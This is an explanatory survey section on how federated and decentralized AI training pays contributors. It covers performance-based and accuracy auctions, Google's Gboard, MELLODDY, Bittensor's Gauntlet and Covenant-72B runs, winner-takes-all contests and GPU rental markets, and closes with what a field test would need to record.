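### Paying for measured gains

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Performance-Based Pricing for Federated Learning via Auction*, consider many buyers competing for the data of one seller, which is either a single organisation or a group acting as one. The buyers have some data of their own but not enough. They cannot know what the seller's data is worth to them before trying it, so each bids an amount per unit of improvement. The seller trains a model with every buyer, measures how much it improves on the buyer's own model, and multiplies the improvement by the bid to get a score. The K buyers with the highest scores win, and each pays the highest losing score.

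| Buyer | Bid per point of accuracy | Points gained | Score | Result when K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 6 | 30 | Wins, pays 18 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 20 | Wins, pays 18 |
| R | 9 | 2 | 18 | Loses |
| S | 3 | 4 | 12 | Loses |

R offers the most per point but has little to gain. A false bid or a false test result can change whether a buyer wins but not what a winner pays, so buyers do best by reporting both truthfully. The seller may want to limit the number of winners because each released model reveals a little more about the seller's data.

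This version maximises the winners' total income from better models, which is 50 here. Like MARL-AFL, it leaves the seller's costs out of "social welfare". These costs matter because the seller has to train with every buyer before it knows who has won. With 100 buyers and ten places, 90 of the models go unused.

A second version has no limit on winners and maximises the seller's profit. The simplest approach would charge everybody the most profitable price, which here is 18, paid by P, Q and R for a total of 54. But R could reduce that price to 12 by lowering its score to 13. One remedy splits the buyers at random into two groups and charges each group the most profitable price for the other, so no buyer can influence its own price. If P and R form one group, they pay 12 each, Q pays 18 and S drops out, for a total of 42. Another remedy draws the price at random, with more profitable prices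 more likely, which makes honesty approximately the best strategy for each buyer. Both versions withhold models from some buyers even though copying them would cost almost nothing, so neither reaches the highest possible welfare once the models exist.

The theory assumes that buyers do not collude. If R agreed to stay out of the auction with two places, P and Q would save 6 each and could share the savings with R. The theory also assumes that losing buyers cannot keep the models they helped to train. Enforcing this would take cryptography or watermarks.

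Buyers pay for gains on test data but earn money from gains in real use. If Q's improvement in real use turned out to be 4 points instead of 5, Q would earn 16 after paying 18. Li, Ding and colleagues simulated 100 and 500 buyers, using a public dataset of ad clicks and a private business dataset. The seller held half of the facts recorded about each person, and each buyer held five others. Choosing winners by test results gave nearly the same total income as choosing them by later results, though buyers near the cut-off sometimes lost money. The simulation pooled the data and fitted simple models, so it tests the auction rules more than it tests federated training.

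### Bidding for correct predictions

Users of a shared model compete in a different way, because a model that is right about one person may have to be wrong about another. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an auction in which users bid for correct predictions. The system trains a classifier, weighting each person's example by their bid. Anyone whose prediction is correct pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it.

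Suppose a classifier cannot tell three patients apart. X and Y are ill and value a correct diagnosis at 3 and 2, while Z is healthy and values one at 4. The classifier predicts "ill" for all three, because 3 + 2 is more than 4. X pays 4 − 2 = 2, Y pays 4 − 3 = 1, and Z pays nothing. If Z's value were 6, the classifier would predict "healthy", which is correct for only one of the three patients but gives a welfare of 6 instead of 5. Raising a bid never makes the bidder's own prediction worse, so these critical payments make honest bidding the best choice.

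The auction maximises users' average gain from correct predictions and treats their payments as a loss to keep small. For a broad class of linear classifiers, Sadi and colleagues prove that expected total payments stay below a fixed limit however many users take part in training. Only users close to the boundary between the two answers ever have to pay, and the zone where this happens narrows as the number of users grows. For classifiers that copy the majority among a person's nearest neighbours, payments grow in proportion to the number of users wherever the labels are noisy, because small contests like the one between X, Y and Z occur throughout the data. In both cases, later users get their predictions free.

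On US census data, training for welfare instead of accuracy raised welfare by up to 5%, often with little loss of accuracy, when the value of a correct prediction was based on hours worked or on the correct answer itself. Several hospitals sharing one federated model could in principle bid in this way over whose patients it serves best. But finding a payment means retraining the model for a series of trial bids, which takes little computation for a linear classifier on one computer but a lot when every retraining uses the owners' devices. The limit on total payments also does not apply to neural networks, which most federated systems train.

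## How deployed systems pay for data and compute

Google trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on data from millions of phones. Daly and colleagues, who built the newest version of the system, describe no bids or payments. Phone owners who do not opt out get a keyboard that predicts their typing a little better.

### More phones than Google could use

During the 38 days that Google's older system spent training a Japanese language model, 35.5 million phones were ready to train, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Google therefore had far more volunteers than it could use, and an auction would mostly have paid people who were already willing to take part for free.

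The newer system requires less of each phone, which only has to upload its encrypted data. It collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The training run had 3,000 rounds with 6,500 places each, or 19.5 million in total, so most uploads were used only once. The phones that were available but sent nothing mostly had no eligible data, and paying for uploads would not have changed that, except perhaps by tempting people to invent data.

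Google also compared an English model from the new system with the one already in use, each on 3.5 million phones. People typed equally fast with both. The new model used a third as much privacy budget (a measure of how much a model can reveal about individuals) and trained in three weeks instead of two months.

These results give little reason to pay phone owners, at least for models this small (the largest so far has 10 million parameters). They are weaker evidence about people who value their privacy highly. The 35.5 million phones presumably exclude those whose owners had opted out, and payment might have persuaded some of those owners to take part.

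### Hospitals and drug companies

Federations of organisations have fewer members, so losing one matters more, but two large ones also ran without auctions. In one, 71 hospitals and research centres published a model in 2022 that outlines brain tumours in scans. Each site kept its own patients' records and, for taking part, received the shared model and credit as an author.

MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with European public funding, brought together ten competing drug companies. They jointly trained the lower layers of a neural network on their records of how chemical compounds behave in laboratory tests. Each company had private upper layers that made predictions for its own tests, so it kept any improvement the shared layers brought to those predictions.

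A company that stays out of the network gets nothing, which avoids the hardest part of the public-good problem. But a member's gain is not tied to its contribution. A company with an unusually large collection of records may help the others more than they help it, and the network's structure does not compensate it for the difference.

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe how a program on a blockchain could make such payments automatically, for example by dividing 100 tokens among members whose updates raised accuracy by at least 2%. Several networks that train language models already pay strangers in roughly this way.

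### From a score to a payment

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. It consists of separate markets called subnets, where "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. The best-documented payment scheme for training is Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anybody could register. A round worked as follows:

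1. **Each miner gets its own portion of the training text.** It trains on that portion, and on more if it has time, then uploads a compressed update before a deadline.
2. **The validator tests a random sample of five miners.** It measures the model's error on some text, applies a scaled-down version of one miner's update, and measures again. The fall in error is the miner's score for the round.
3. **The scores become a rating.** Raw scores vary too much from round to round to compare, so the validator ranks the five miners and updates a running rating for each, much as chess ratings work.
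4. **The validator checks for copying.** An honest update should help more on the miner's own portion than on random text. Miners whose updates repeatedly fail this test lose most of their rating's value. Those who upload late or fall out of step with the shared model lose points too.
5. **The final scores determine each miner's share of the tokens.** The validator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and pays in proportion to them.

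Suppose three miners have final scores of 2, 4 and 8. Subtracting the lowest score from each gives 0, 2 and 6, and squaring gives 0, 4 and 36. The best miner gets 90% of the tokens, the second 10% and the third nothing.

Squaring discourages miners from splitting their resources. If a miner's score above the lowest were proportional to its computing power, ten GPUs working as one miner would earn 100 units, while ten miners with one GPU each would earn 10 units in total. But ten copies of the ten-GPU update would earn 1,000 units, so the deterrent depends on the test for copying. That test may miss a miner with two names who trains one update on both portions of data, changes it slightly and submits it twice.

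The validator combines only the best 15 updates, with equal weights. After 20,000 rounds, the model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the same as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. On two other tests, the models' scores differed by at most half a point. The model's error fell faster than the conventional model's in the first half of the run, which suggests that miners processed more text than the minimum. Since nobody measured how much they processed, the comparison does not show which method used less compute.

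### Larger runs

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text (words or parts of words). Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that the finished model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

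At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and 16.9 had their updates included. The operators kept the rest partly as a reserve to replace any participant who dropped out.

The participants trained on public web text that the operators had prepared. They sold computing power and skill, and nobody brought private data. We can therefore learn a good deal from these runs about paying for compute, but almost nothing about paying a hospital for its scans.

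### Cheating, stake and control

Some miners copied other miners' updates from the shared storage, and others did good work until their ratings rose, then switched off their machines and kept earning rewards from those ratings. *τemplar*, an explanatory page about the subnet that ran Gauntlet, also describes an attack one Christmas Day in which someone disrupted the whole subnet by sending updates with enormous values. The developers spent 48 hours on repairs. In the 72-billion-parameter run, the system rescaled each update to the median size so that no single participant could dominate the average.

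Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed almost two years of records from all 64 Bittensor subnets, up to February 2025. Miners' token rewards were more strongly correlated with their stake, the tokens they had locked up in the network (0.50 to 0.80), than with their performance (0.10 to 0.30).

These figures should be treated with some caution. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which runs a competing platform. Performance is measured by validators' scores, and miners who earn a lot may keep their earnings as stake, which would produce the same correlation. The records cover every kind of AI task, and they end just before Bittensor changed its token rules.

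The supply of tokens can also stop. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter run, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending token payments to the company's subnets. Steeves replied that he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The token lost 15% of its value within two hours of Covenant's announcement, so miners who held their pay in TAO lost money regardless of whether Steeves had suspended payments.

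### Winner takes all

Another Bittensor subnet at first gave its whole reward to the miner with the best model. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this encouraged miners to hoard their models. The new design, IOTA, pays miners in proportion to the work they do.

Teutonic, the successor to Covenant's old subnet, instead has miners compete to improve a complete model. TAO Daily's *teutonic sn3 is cooking a 24b looped transformer* explains that the reigning "king" collects all the subnet's rewards until a challenger beats it. The subnet no longer averages updates, so its training is no longer federated.

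According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a 2026 contest produced 203 changes of leader in 2,163 duels over 70 days. A challenger had to beat the leader by a minimum margin at a significance level of 0.001, so luck alone should have produced only about two changes of leader if no challenger had been better. The best model, with only 8.6 billion parameters, averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The developers have not documented their training data or whether the test questions had leaked into it, so it is unclear how much of this lead is real.

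A king's model is public, and challengers start from it. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) analyses this weakness in open contests outside Bittensor. Under winner-takes-all, somebody who copies the leader's work and adds 0.01 to the score takes the whole prize. The paper favours paying for each improvement in proportion to the progress it makes. If one miner lowers the error by 0.100 and the next by 0.002, the first earns 50 times as much, however long each leads. A miner also gains nothing by splitting one improvement into two or by using two names.

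This holds when the scores are exact, but noisy scores sometimes let useless changes pass. In Zanolini and Le's own training runs, a test accepted a renamed variable, which changes nothing, 8 times out of 20. They suggest a per-submission fee at least as large as the average gain from luck.

### Why paying by score is not an auction

None of these miners states a price. The network fixes the total reward, and the scores only divide it. Economists call this a contest.

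Suppose a subnet pays out 100 euros a day, and every miner does equally good work at a cost of 5 euros a day. Miners keep joining until each earns only its costs, which happens at 20 miners. If the subnet needs only ten, it pays 100 euros a day for work it could have bought for about 50. The costs of the other ten miners also reduce welfare by 50 euros a day, less any value those miners have as a reserve. An auction would avoid these extra costs because the losing miners never start work.

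The operator could cut the reward to 50 euros, but it would have to guess that figure because no miner has reported its costs. Templar's operators did something similar. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, they withheld half of the miners' tokens during the 72-billion-parameter run. After it ended, they withheld 95% and gave the rest to the top miner. Such a reward works like a posted price that the operator adjusts by trial and error.

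Scoring removes a miner's incentive to misreport its hardware or data, which most of the auctions in earlier sections fail to do. An auction could use the same scores to check winners' work, but it would then need a rule for paying winners who deliver less than they promised.

### Markets that take bids for GPUs

Markets for rented computers come closer to auctions. In 2009 Amazon began renting spare machines to bidders. Customers named the most they would pay, everybody who got a machine paid the same current price, and customers lost their machines when that price rose above their bids. In 2011 Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues concluded from the price records that Amazon probably set most prices through a hidden, randomly changing minimum, not through competition between bidders. In late 2017 Amazon switched to prices that change slowly with longer-term supply and demand. Customers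 can still set a maximum price, but they no longer have to bid.

Two newer marketplaces let people rent out their own machines. On Vast.ai, renters can bid for interruptible time, and a higher bid pauses the lower bidder's work. Akash runs reverse auctions in which a customer describes the machine it needs, providers bid, and the customer picks one and pays its price. Because the winning provider is paid what it bid, providers have a reason to bid above their costs.

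Federated learning needs several things that these markets do not sell:

- **Data quality.** The customer brings its own data, so one provider's GPU hour is nearly as good as another's of the same type. The bids contain nothing like a hospital's mix of cases.
- **Deadlines.** Providers sell time on a machine and do not promise a finished update. A training job can usually resume after an interruption, but an owner that loses its machine halfway through a federated round may miss the round altogether.
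- **Verification.** Renters run their own software and can inspect the results. A federated buyer sees only the update, and under secure aggregation not even that.

Rental prices could still help an auctioneer interpret bids. If eight GPUs rent for 3 euros an hour each, a company that uses them for a full day of federated training gives up 576 euros in rent. When the company bids 2,000 euros, the auctioneer can see that roughly 1,400 is for data, privacy, staff time and profit. The same comparison works for token networks, where GPU owners will probably leave when renting pays better.

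### What a field test would have to record

Costs are the hardest thing to observe in a real auction. In the market with three hospitals, for example, a researcher who sees the payments of 30 and 25 cannot work out the welfare of 60 without also knowing the hospitals' costs. Real hospitals may not bid those costs even under a truthful payment rule, so the test has to check whether they do.

| What to record | What it would show |
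|---|---|
| Everyone invited, including those who declined or lost | Whether the auction attracts owners who would not volunteer |
| Staff hours, electricity and legal fees | Whether bids match costs |
| Claims about data, and an audit of some of them | How much owners exaggerate |
| Late and missing updates | Whether winners deliver |
| Time and money spent on running the auction | Whether a posted price would have been cheaper |
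| The model's value under the auction and under random selection, with equal budgets | Whether choosing by bid improves the model |

A data owner's costs include staff hours, electricity and lost privacy, but no invoice records the lost privacy. A buyer can check for inflated bids by returning to some of the losers after the last round with an unannounced offer slightly below their bids. An owner that accepts must have bid more than its cost. This works only once, because owners who expect a second offer will raise their first bid.

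Comparing an auction with random selection requires separate groups of owners, because people who have just been paid may no longer volunteer. The keyboard figures show why the comparison should also include unpaid volunteers. An auction that beats random selection at the same cost could still not be worth paying for if enough suitable owners would take part for free.

None of the auctions in the earlier sections has a reported trial in which independent owners bid for real money, though companies may have run private trials. The computers in *FMore*'s cluster test had no owners who could refuse to join, inflate a bid or seek legal review of the contract. A Bittensor subnet where miners submit prices would be an inexpensive first experiment, because Bittensor already has public records of registrations, scores and payments. It would test only the sale of compute, since the miners train on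 public text.
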